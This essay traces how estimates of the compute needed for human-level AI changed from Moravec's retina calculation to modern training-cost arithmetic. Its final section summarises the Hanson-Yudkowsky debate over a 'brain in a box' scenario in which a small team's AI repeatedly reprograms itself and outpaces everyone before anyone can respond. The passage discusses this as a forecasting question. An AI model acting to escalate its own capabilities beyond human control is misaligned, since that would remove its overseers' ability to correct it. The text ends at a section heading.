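# How expectations about the hardware needed for advanced AI have changed since the mid-2000s

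## What does it mean to say that an AI needs a certain amount of hardware?

Compute is the amount of calculation that a computer system uses or has available or, more loosely, the chips that supply it. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have long argued about how much compute a machine would need to do the intellectual work that people do. Most of them call such a machine human-level AI, though they define the term differently. Their expectations have changed a good deal since the mid-2000s, when some writers thought that a few programmers with ordinary computers could build one once they had the right idea. By 2026 most attention had moved to companies that train AI systems in data centres. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks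 the industry.

Estimates differ partly because people have changed their minds and partly because they were answering different questions. Running a finished AI can take many thousands of times less hardware than creating it, so two very different estimates may both be right.

### Amounts and speeds

A FLOP is one floating-point operation: an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores in a format like scientific notation. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Joe Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, uses this definition. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. A job of 10²⁰ FLOP (a 1 with twenty zeros) takes a machine that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a million seconds, or about twelve days. The spelling varies and is easy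 to misread. For example, *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed.

### Running, training and looking for a method

Running compute, also called inference compute, is the FLOP/s a finished system needs to operate. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it. Programmers have a computer develop a modern AI system's behaviour through training, rather than writing it by hand. The computer runs the system again and again on a great many examples, adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the results improve. Carlsmith uses AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that trained on about 5 million games, to make the point that hardware good enough to run a system may be far from enough to create it.

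People most often forget the requirement for experimental compute, the FLOP that a project uses on trials and failed runs while it looks for a method that works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went on the final training runs of models it released. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These numbers are rough. The OpenAI totals are based on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The percentages are also shares of money, and since experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, the final runs' share of FLOP could be higher.

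Published figures for training compute can mislead because they normally leave out experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but more in total when experiments are included, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. The final run understates the compute a small project needs if it has to discover the method itself, but the project can skip much of that search if others have already shown what works. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this saving among companies behind the leaders and found that MiniMax fits the pattern but Z.ai does not, which leaves the question open.

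### Two rules of thumb, and an example

Simple formulas give the amount of compute needed to train and run a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Language models process text in tokens, each of which is a short word or part of a word.

- Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Running FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

Both come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which used them to fit scaling laws, formulas for how a model's error falls as parameters, data and compute grow. In the forward pass, when a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how a small change to each parameter would have altered the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the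 forward pass, which adds about 4 FLOP per parameter.

The rules leave out the work of comparing each token with the others in the text, which is small unless the text is very long. They also assume a "dense" model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. Researchers also count parameters differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues exclude the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, while a well-known later study includes it. The training rule is still good enough for legal use. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, offers it to companies that must work out whether a model crosses a compute threshold in the EU's AI Act.

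Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters (100 billion) on 2 × 10¹² tokens (2 trillion) of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs that went on sale in October 2022, runs at about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets* lists its launch price as $1,599. At full use, one card would take 1.45 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 458 years, to train the model. Ten thousand cards that split the work perfectly would take about 17 days. The cards would cost about $16 million, not including the buildings, the network or the 4.5 megawatts of electricity.

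Running the finished model takes much less computing power. Generating ten tokens a second, faster than most people read aloud, requires 2 × 10¹¹ × 10 = 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or about 2.4% of what the one card can do.

The 458-year figure assumes a particular numerical precision and a card running at full speed. NVIDIA, the card's maker, lists 82.6 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but 165.2 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 660.6 trillion for 8-bit numbers in circuits built for multiplying matrices. Nobody achieves full speed in practice. The Commission's second method of estimating training compute multiplies the number of chips by the time, the peak speed and the percentage of that speed the chips actually reach. Denain and Wu put that percentage at 15–35% for the main phase of training on the data-centre chips they studied.

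| Assumption about the card | One card | 10,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic, full use | 458 years | 17 days |
| 16-bit arithmetic, full use | 230 years | 8 days |
| 8-bit arithmetic, full use | 58 years | 2 days |
| 32-bit arithmetic, 15–35% use | 1,300–3,100 years | 48–112 days |

The most favourable row still gives 58 years for one card.

### Memory

The gaming card can therefore do arithmetic fast enough to run the model forty times over, but the model does not fit in its memory. The card has 24 gigabytes (GB), and 100 billion parameters take up 200 GB at the common precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes a compression method that stores each parameter in three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. At three bits, the example model still needs 37.5 GB. Fitting it on one card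 would take fewer than two bits per parameter, even if no room were left for working memory.

More memory would not be enough either, because the chip also has to move the data. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip fetches every parameter from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. The RTX 4090 can move about 1,000 GB a second. If it had room for the whole model at 16 bits, fetching the 200 GB of parameters would take a fifth of a second, so the card would write about five tokens a second, although its arithmetic circuits are fast enough for more than 400. Reaching the ten tokens a second considered earlier would require compressing the model.

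Engineers express this as arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP that a task performs for each byte it fetches. A task's maximum speed is the lower of the chip's peak FLOP/s and its memory bandwidth (bytes per second) multiplied by the intensity. Writing for one user at 16 bits has an intensity of about 1, and this card needs about 82 to use its circuits fully. Data centres raise the intensity by serving many users at once, so that each fetch of the parameters is used for all of them. But each conversation also needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results. Patel and Singh calculate that for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, this cache takes 19.3 GB at a length of about 4,000 tokens, most of a gaming card's memory for a single conversation. A later 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, with a more memory-efficient design, needs 1.3 GB.

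Some designs further weaken the link between how much arithmetic a model does and how much memory it needs. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its parts, but all the parts have to stay in memory. Mixtral 8×7B uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token, so it takes far less compute to run than its memory requirement would suggest.

Training takes even more memory, because the computer must also store information about how to change each parameter. Gholami and colleagues divide a chip's memory in bytes by six to get a rough upper limit on the number of parameters in a model it can train, which is about 4 billion for 24 GB. By that measure, the 458-year calculation is optimistic, because the example model would need at least 25 cards just to hold it, and passing data between the cards would take more time. Gholami and colleagues also find that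 over two decades, the peak speed of server chips grew 3-fold every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. The total increases were roughly 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold, so an estimate in FLOP/s alone is a worse guide to real hardware than it once was.

Researchers disagree about how much this would hamper a quite different kind of AI. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, thinks the RTX 4090's bandwidth is plenty for a program that works like the brain. He guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB of information, which the card could read a hundred times a second. He reports criticism from Jacob Cannell, who expects that training such a system would take about a thousand graphics chips because of its memory needs rather than the arithmetic involved. In 2024 Byrnes raised his guess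 to 100 GB, partly because some people have memorised thousands of books. That much would not fit in the card's memory, but he stood by his overall conclusion.

### Requirements have a method and a date

No task has a hardware requirement in the abstract. It has one for a given method, and methods improve; an OpenAI estimate that Byrnes quotes put the gain at 44-fold over seven years. Chips get cheaper as well. In 2020 Carlsmith gave about $10,000 as the price of a V100, a data-centre chip that reached up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Two years later the RTX 4090 offered rather more 16-bit speed for $1,599, about ten times as much per dollar. (Data-centre chips sell at a premium, so part of that gap has nothing to do with progress.)

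Together these trends can quickly move a capability from the data centre to the desktop. The best openly published models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several tests, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

Undated claims about hardware are therefore hard to assess, and more careful authors attach a date. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 is enough to run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. His estimate applies three years after the method becomes widely known, once people have spent that time refining it, and the first version could be far less efficient. Byrnes also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would not be surprised if people eventually got general intelligence to run on a home computer from 1995, though he adds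 that getting close might take a hundred years, or a thousand.

### Running on one computer and being made on one

Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 16 GB, so the model can run on a single RTX 4090. Patel and Singh estimate that Meta used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train it, which would take the same card about 275 years. Evidence that a model can run on one computer is therefore not evidence that one computer could train it.

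Developers can use more computation in training to get a model that needs less to run. The older Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, only slightly more than the small model, but it needs almost nine times as much arithmetic for every token it generates. The training totals are close because Meta trained the small model on 15 trillion tokens and the large one on 2 trillion.

The gap between the two claims depends on how the system learns. In the worked example, training takes as much arithmetic as 19,000 years of writing at ten tokens a second. Byrnes cites a figure of "several hundred million" from Holden Karnofsky for the ratio between training an advanced AI and running it. He compares this with a human case, in which raising a child to be a competent engineer of 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. He admits that he has no good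 explanation for the difference. If AI could learn at something like the human ratio, a system that ran on a gaming PC could also be trained on one in about 20 years, or on a thousand of them in a week if the work divided cleanly.

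## How much hardware was human-level AI thought to need in the mid-2000s?

No human-level AI existed in the mid-2000s, so nobody could measure how much computation one takes, and most forecasters started from the brain. They estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, then used price trends to predict when people could afford such a machine. These estimates covered the computation needed to run a human-level system, but forecasters said much less about how much it would take to produce one.

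Researchers also disagreed about how much the figure mattered. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought slow computers had held AI back and that AI would now improve about as fast as hardware did. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders and once Moravec's adviser, thought computers had been fast enough for decades and that researchers lacked the right ideas.

### From the retina to the whole brain

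Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers had already taught computers to do. The retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye, does more than detect light. Its nerve cells compare neighbouring points and successive moments, and the optic nerve carries the results to the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Robot-vision programs make similar detections, so Moravec could match one against the other:

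1. The retina processes about ten images a second, with a million detections in each, which makes 10⁷ detections a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec gave his result as 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, so Grace (2015), a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, used a formula fitted to real computers to convert his figure to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The difference between the two units hardly matters for estimates this rough.

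The third step is the weakest. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres and the brain is at least 30,000 times larger. In the 1980s he had scaled up by neuron count instead and arrived at 10¹³ for the whole brain. The neuron counts in the 1998 paper (100 million for the retina, 100 billion for the brain) would give a ratio of only 1,000 and a total of 10¹². He preferred volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and a large neuron with many connections may do as much as several small ones.

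Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience researcher who commented on the paper, doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain, because it is flat, regular and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He roughly estimated that groups of cortical neurons exchange 10¹⁶ signals a second, a hundred times Moravec's total of 10¹⁴. Moravec replied that relying on the retina could bias his figure in either direction. The retina has to be thin and transparent, so evolution may have packed its computation unusually tightly, which would make the figure too high. But the figure would be too low if evolution had found better designs for the rest of the brain, which is free of that constraint.

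Moravec also checked his estimate for the brain against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. Deep Blue's chess hardware therefore did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, or one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. The check adds little, because nobody had measured that efficiency and one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

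### Moravec's changing dates

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how his figures changed. In the early 1970s he was writing programs that judged distance from pairs of images, and the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even that in real time. He compared switching events in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that the brain was equivalent to 10¹² operations a second. AI researchers' computers performed about 10⁶ at the time, and his colleagues thought him a terrible pessimist.

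In 1974 he worked out that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million microprocessors and reach 10¹² in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he no longer expected such a project, but thought a supercomputer could have the necessary power in about 20 years if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did. In the mid-1980s he raised the requirement to 10¹³ and predicted a $10,000 computer of that speed by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it to 10¹⁴, which he expected in a $1,000 personal computer by about 2030.

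Moravec's date moved from about 1984 to about 2030. The requirement had risen 100-fold, but most of the delay came from the more than million-fold fall in the budget he assumed. His forecasts of what hardware could do were good. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second (Bostrom 1998, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*), very close to what he had expected two decades earlier.

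Moravec's evidence that hardware sets the pace of AI progress came from the field's history. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a summary of a book chapter, describes a "long stall" from 1960 to 1990. Computers improved enormously, but the money available for each one fell just as fast. AI groups went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, and their programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout. After 1990, the computing power available to each program doubled roughly every year, and programs soon began to read printed text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

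The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Moravec's 1998 paper, thought its examples were badly chosen. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech precisely because computer speed limited those fields, and had picked problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. He therefore considered progress in the first group weak evidence about the second. Moravec answered that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" by trying to capture only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human competence is unconscious, and that reproducing it would take trillions of operations a second as well as trillions of bytes of knowledge. Moravec thus partly conceded Hanson's point, since faster chips do not supply the knowledge.

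Hanson also asked whether it would help to dismiss most researchers and spend their funding on computers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model. If 1,000 researchers each have a computer that costs as much as they do, and the price of computing halves every year, they reach brain-scale hardware in year 20. Ten researchers with supercomputers reach it in year 14. But even Moravec, the best-known advocate of hardware, expected the search for a method to take a lot of people. He did not believe that ten could get through enough trial and error in the time, because discoveries depend partly on luck, and luck depends on the number of attempts.

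### Why simulating neurons costs more

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford University, used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the bottom of a range and calculated the top by counting signals in the brain. He assumed that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, that each neuron has 5,000 synapses (the junctions through which neurons pass signals), and that each synapse carries 100 signals a second, with 5 bits of information in each signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the true requirement might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise.

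The low end of the range assumes a program that matches the brain's function, and the high end assumes one that simulates its neurons. A program that matches function can use the shortest calculation that produces the right results, while a simulation has to work out what every part does along the way. A computer can multiply two numbers in one operation, but it would need a huge number of operations to simulate the voltages inside a pocket calculator multiplying the same numbers. Moravec's figure comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. He agreed that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he was assuming very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together.

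IBM and a Swiss institute launched the Blue Brain project in 2005 and planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in fine detail on a computer running at 22.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is about 2.3 billion FLOP/s per neuron, some two million times what Moravec allowed per neuron. In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

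Sandberg and Bostrom made a more systematic attempt in 2008, in a study of what it would take to copy a particular brain into a computer. Grace lists the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible:

- **Spiking neural network, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.** The program keeps track of when each neuron fires and how strong each connection is.
- **Electrophysiology, 10²² FLOP/s.** It also divides the neurons into about 10¹⁵ small compartments and calculates the voltages and currents in each. Every compartment takes about 1,000 FLOP, 10,000 times a second.
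- **Metabolome, 10²⁵ FLOP/s.** It also follows the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals in each of 10¹⁶ compartments.

These numbers are so much higher than Moravec's partly because copying an individual's brain means preserving that person's memories and habits, whereas Moravec only wanted a machine with similar abilities. The great attraction of simulation is that hardware can substitute for understanding how the brain as a whole produces intelligence. The programmers would still need detailed data about the brain's parts and how they interact.

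Moravec's approach requires knowing how to replace a thousand neurons with a shorter calculation. Bostrom thought researchers might learn this only by experimenting on a complete artificial brain. In that case, the first human-level AI would have to be built without these shorter calculations, on hardware nearer the top of his range.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and writer, published the best-known forecast of the period in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. As Grace quotes him, he believed 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to functionally reproduce human intelligence. He had reached about the same figure in 1999 by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. In his 2008 Scientific American article *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by around 2020 and the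 software to be largely ready by 2029.

Kurzweil's later dates depended on an even steeper fall in prices. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument that the "Singularity", when technical change becomes too fast for unaided people to follow, would come in 2045. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶, as much as all living human brains combined, by the mid-2040s. That is a billion-fold improvement in 15 years or less. Grace put the actual rate in 2015 at about tenfold every four years, and at that rate a billion-fold improvement would take about 36 years.

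AI Impacts (2015) found published estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Forecasters could tolerate a good deal of uncertainty because, with steady exponential progress at Grace's rate, a tenfold error shifts the forecast date by only four years. But the full published range spans a factor of 10¹⁶, which corresponds to 64 years.

### The view that software was the obstacle

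McCarthy (2007) thought hardware was not the obstacle, writing in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of 30 years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He gave no figure, but the mainframes in AI laboratories in the 1970s ran at about 10⁶ operations a second and the fastest supercomputer at about 10⁸. His claim therefore implies a requirement between a million and a hundred million times lower than Moravec's.

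McCarthy thought that when a program needs a lot of computation to do something people do easily, its designers have failed to understand the task. His main example was the chess computer Deep Blue. People divide a chess position into parts, study each one and then consider how they interact, whereas Deep Blue treated the board as a whole and made up for it with many millions of times as much computation. He expected that a better understanding of the human method would lead to human-level chess programs that used far less computation. He thought the same lack of understanding explained why programs were still very bad at the board game Go, a "scandalous weakness" that he expected research to overcome sooner or later.

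On this view, nobody can predict when AI will arrive, because forecasters can extrapolate the fall in hardware prices but not the discovery of fundamental ideas. Moravec recalls McCarthy joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Marvin Minsky, another of AI's founders, took a similar position. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI* (2007), says on the Foresight Institute's website that Minsky kept insisting that existing processing power was adequate. Hall took this to mean a good personal computer of 2007, which ran at about 10¹¹ operations a second. His own guess was about 3 × 10¹³, closer to Moravec's. He got it by averaging Moravec's two later figures and allowing for the brain not running at full power all the time. Hall also thought that scarce hardware had distorted AI research, because people had spent decades looking for methods that ran quickly on slow machines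 when they did not yet have a method for general intelligence that worked at any speed.

The Singularity Institute, a small Californian research organisation concerned about the dangers of AI, agreed with McCarthy that the main difficulty was software. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) summarised the views of the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and that Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power for a given price, would not solve it. They added that most of the field also saw software as the bottleneck. They worried that by the time someone found the right program, there might be a glut of hardware to run it on.

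No survey is cited to show that this was the majority view, but people on both sides described the field similarly. McCarthy wrote that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary. Moravec, who thought they were wrong, complained that McCarthy's attitude had passed to generations of students. However, the claim that AI needs new ideas is weaker than the claim that old computers would have been enough, which McCarthy presented as his own opinion.

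| Author and year | Method | Operations per second | Predicted date of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Switching events in the brain and in circuits | 10¹² | About 1984, for a few billion dollars |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10¹³ | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | Before 2030, for $1,000 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Moravec's figure up to a count of all signals | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 2004–2008 (low) or 2015–2024 (high), in the best supercomputers |
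| Kurzweil, 2005 | Functional copy of the brain | 10¹⁶ | About 2020, for $1,000 |
| McCarthy, 2007 | Opinion, no calculation | 10⁶ to 10⁸ (speed of 1970s computers) | Already available by 1977 |
| Minsky, as Hall reports in 2007 | Opinion, no calculation | 10¹¹ | Already available |
| Hall, 2007 | Average of Moravec's figures, adjusted | 3 × 10¹³ | About 2020, for $1,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Simulation of firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042, for $1 million |
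| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Simulation of electrical activity | 10²² | 2033–2068, for $1 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Simulation of cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087, for $1 million |

In each of the last three rows, the earlier date assumes that prices follow the trend for supercomputers, and the later date assumes that they follow the slower trend for ordinary computers.

### What brain-scale hardware came to cost

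Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008, as Bostrom had predicted. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October 2005. Such machines still cost far more than most research groups could afford. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that ran at just over 10¹³, for what Moravec calls a record low cost of about $6 million. At the same price per operation a second, a machine ten times as fast would have cost about $60 million. Hall's 2007 book gives a price of $30 million for a Blue Gene machine somewhat above 10¹⁴.

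| Year | Hardware and price | Cost of 10¹⁴ operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Virginia Tech's cluster, 10¹³ for $6 million | $60 million |
| 2007 | IBM Blue Gene, over 10¹⁴ for $30 million | Under $30 million |
| 2009 | Graphics chips, 2 × 10¹² for $500 | $25,000 |
| 2015 | Grace's estimate, $3 for 10⁹ | $300,000, or about $10 an hour |
| 2022 | RTX 4090 gaming card, 8.3 × 10¹³ for $1,599 | $1,900 |

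The price appears to rise between 2009 and 2015 because the two figures measure different things. Hall quoted the price of the graphics chips alone, presumably at their maximum speed. Grace's estimate is about $10 an hour for 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is consistent with her purchase price if a machine lasts about three years. The cost fell about 30,000-fold between the 2004 cluster and the 2022 gaming card, again close to tenfold every four years.

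Moravec's $1,000 machine therefore arrived early, at least by this measure. A thousand dollars in 1998 had about the buying power of $1,800 in 2022. Reaching 10¹⁴ FLOP/s took slightly more than one RTX 4090 at ordinary 32-bit precision, and less than one at 16 bits. The rest of the computer cost extra, but consumers could buy hardware this fast from October 2022.

Moravec had lost confidence in the date by then. Grace quotes him as saying in 2009 that home computers had reached only about 10,000 MIPS and would need another 20 or 30 years to close the gap. That same year, Hall was surprised that progress was so far ahead of schedule, because graphics chips had made a machine on Moravec's scale affordable for hobbyists. They probably differed because Moravec was counting only the main processor. In 1998 Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, had told him that the cheap machine need not be a general-purpose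 computer and might reach the target sooner with added chips for particular kinds of calculation. Moravec replied that the advantage of special hardware was often short-lived, though he named graphics as one of the exceptions.

Memory has not kept up with processing speed. Moravec put the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, or one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, and noted that computers had always had roughly one byte of memory for each instruction per second. At that ratio, a machine as fast as an RTX 4090 would have about 80 terabytes. The card has 24 gigabytes, less than 1/4,000 of Moravec's figure for the brain. Human-level AI may need far less than 100 terabytes, however, since Byrnes's later guess for an adult brain is about a thousandth of that.

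Kurzweil's forecast was less accurate, though he extended the same kind of trend. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2020. In 2022, $1,000 spent on the gaming card bought about 5 × 10¹³ at 32 bits or 4 × 10¹⁴ at 8 bits, which fell short of his forecast by a factor of 190 or 24, respectively. His requirement was a hundred times higher than Moravec's, and he expected $1,000 to meet it sooner.

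### Brain-scale hardware without human-level AI

When supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, Bostrom observed that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This was only weak evidence against the view that AI depended mainly on hardware, because AI researchers could not use the world's best machines. Bostrom had allowed up to ten more years for them to get the same computing power. By 2015, anyone could rent that much computing power for about ten dollars an hour, but there was still no human-level AI.

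Grace explained that if the brain uses simple methods and hardware is nearly all that matters, human-level AI should appear soon after researchers get enough hardware. If people were sure they had passed the necessary amount and nothing had happened, they could rule out that possibility and start to doubt milder versions of it. But they couldn't be sure, because at her 2015 prices, running a human-level AI could cost anything from $3 an hour on Moravec's estimate to $1 trillion an hour on the most detailed of Sandberg and Bostrom's. Computers were quite possibly still much too slow.

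Moravec correctly predicted when 10¹⁴ operations a second would cost about $1,000, which is good evidence that he understood the computer industry. But his prediction would have been just as accurate if the brain had turned out to need 10¹² or 10²⁰ operations a second, so it doesn't show that his estimate for the brain was right. The only support for that estimate is the argument from the retina, which Carlsmith re-examined in 2020.

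The failure of AI to appear on cheap hardware fits McCarthy's view, but it does not confirm his stronger claim that 1970s computers would have been enough, and nobody has built a human-level AI on one. Progress in Go also went against his expectations. Go programs did overcome their weakness, but AlphaGo Zero did so by training on millions of games, a far less economical method than he had hoped for.

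The forecasts also included little about training. Running the example 100-billion-parameter language model at ten tokens a second takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, only 2% of Moravec's figure for a brain. But a computer running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would take about 380 years to train it. Moravec partly anticipated this in 1998, when he suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer, then copy the results into each robot. A machine running at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 1,000 times his brain figure, would train the example model in about 139 days.

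Moravec was most wrong about how much people would pay. In 1998 he could not see why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so he waited for the $1,000 machine. David Villa, another commenter, thought it would be worth the money just to prove it could be done. Grace pointed out that a $1,000 artificial brain working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour, far less than its work would be worth, and she expected someone to build one by the time it cost $1 million. In his reply to Hanson, Moravec conceded that "Microsoft or someone else" might give its researchers much more computing power, which he thought would speed up the work somewhat.

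## Why did some expect a small team with few computers to reach superintelligence?

If the world already had enough computing power and lacked only the right program, the first people to find that program might need very little hardware of their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute took this possibility seriously in the 2000s. They expected one project's AI could go from unimpressive to far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours, which people in the field call a fast local takeoff or "foom".

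Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec's examples, thought this unlikely. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts in 2008 and again in person in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) contains the posts and a transcript of the live debate.

At the live debate, Yudkowsky called his scenario "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had taken from someone else. In this scenario, a team much like the small AI projects of the time has some deep new insights and combines them with other researchers' published work. It works in its basement until it has an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Each round of reprogramming makes the AI smarter, and so better at the next round. The mathematician I. J. Good had called this process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

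The argument has five steps:

1. General intelligence rests on a few deep insights, some of which researchers already have.
2. A small team can find the ones that are missing.
3. The program it then builds can improve itself, and the improvements feed on each other.
4. Hardware is already plentiful, so the program does not have to wait for more.
5. The project therefore gets far ahead before anyone can copy it or respond.

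Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do most mental work and that the economy might then grow much faster. He gave the basement scenario a small probability and was glad somebody was working on it. But he did not think it was the most likely outcome, and he objected to most of the steps.

### A few insights or a lot of knowledge

Yudkowsky thought the brain's design had to be fairly simple because the genome has little room to describe it. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, and he took at least 90% of it to be junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes for the whole body, including the brain, which is much less than Microsoft's Windows Vista. He then compared what cognitive scientists understood with what they did not, and guessed that AI needed about ten more advances the size of Judea Pearl's work on reasoning about probability and causes. He thought the number was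 certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred, though he admitted that the estimate was largely intuition.

He also pointed to chimpanzees. Their line split from ours only about five million years ago, which he considered too little time for evolution to build much complex new machinery. Chimpanzee brains have almost exactly the same areas as human brains, but no chimpanzee does science. A modest change in design therefore seemed to have made an enormous difference to what the brain could do.

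Hanson thought a mind's power comes mostly from the many facts, routines and strategies it has picked up. He compared a mind to New York, which is a great city because so many people do so many particular things there. He predicted that few people would move to a better-planned city built in the desert. He thought humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees because language let humans pass on what they learned and accumulate it over generations. He added that chimpanzees cannot do even our simplest jobs mainly because, like most animals, they won't take orders.

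After the debate, Hanson (2011) gave further reasons in *Debating Yudkowsky* to think that big insights into the design of minds are rare. Research finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and he expected the same to be true of intelligence because it covers such a wide range of tasks. Older AI researchers had told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He also thought that most successes in AI came when hardware got cheap enough to apply old methods "more vigorously".

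The genome argument is better than it may look, but it limits only the size of the design a brain starts with. A newborn baby has the whole design and cannot do any science, so the argument leaves open how much a mind has to learn before it is useful. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with the right design could very quickly learn most of what it needed from the Internet, because people had already written it down. Much of the disagreement is about whether a clever but ignorant program could learn that fast. Hanson thought it would need an almost inconceivable advantage at learning to catch up with a whole civilisation by itself.

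### Whether a small team could find them

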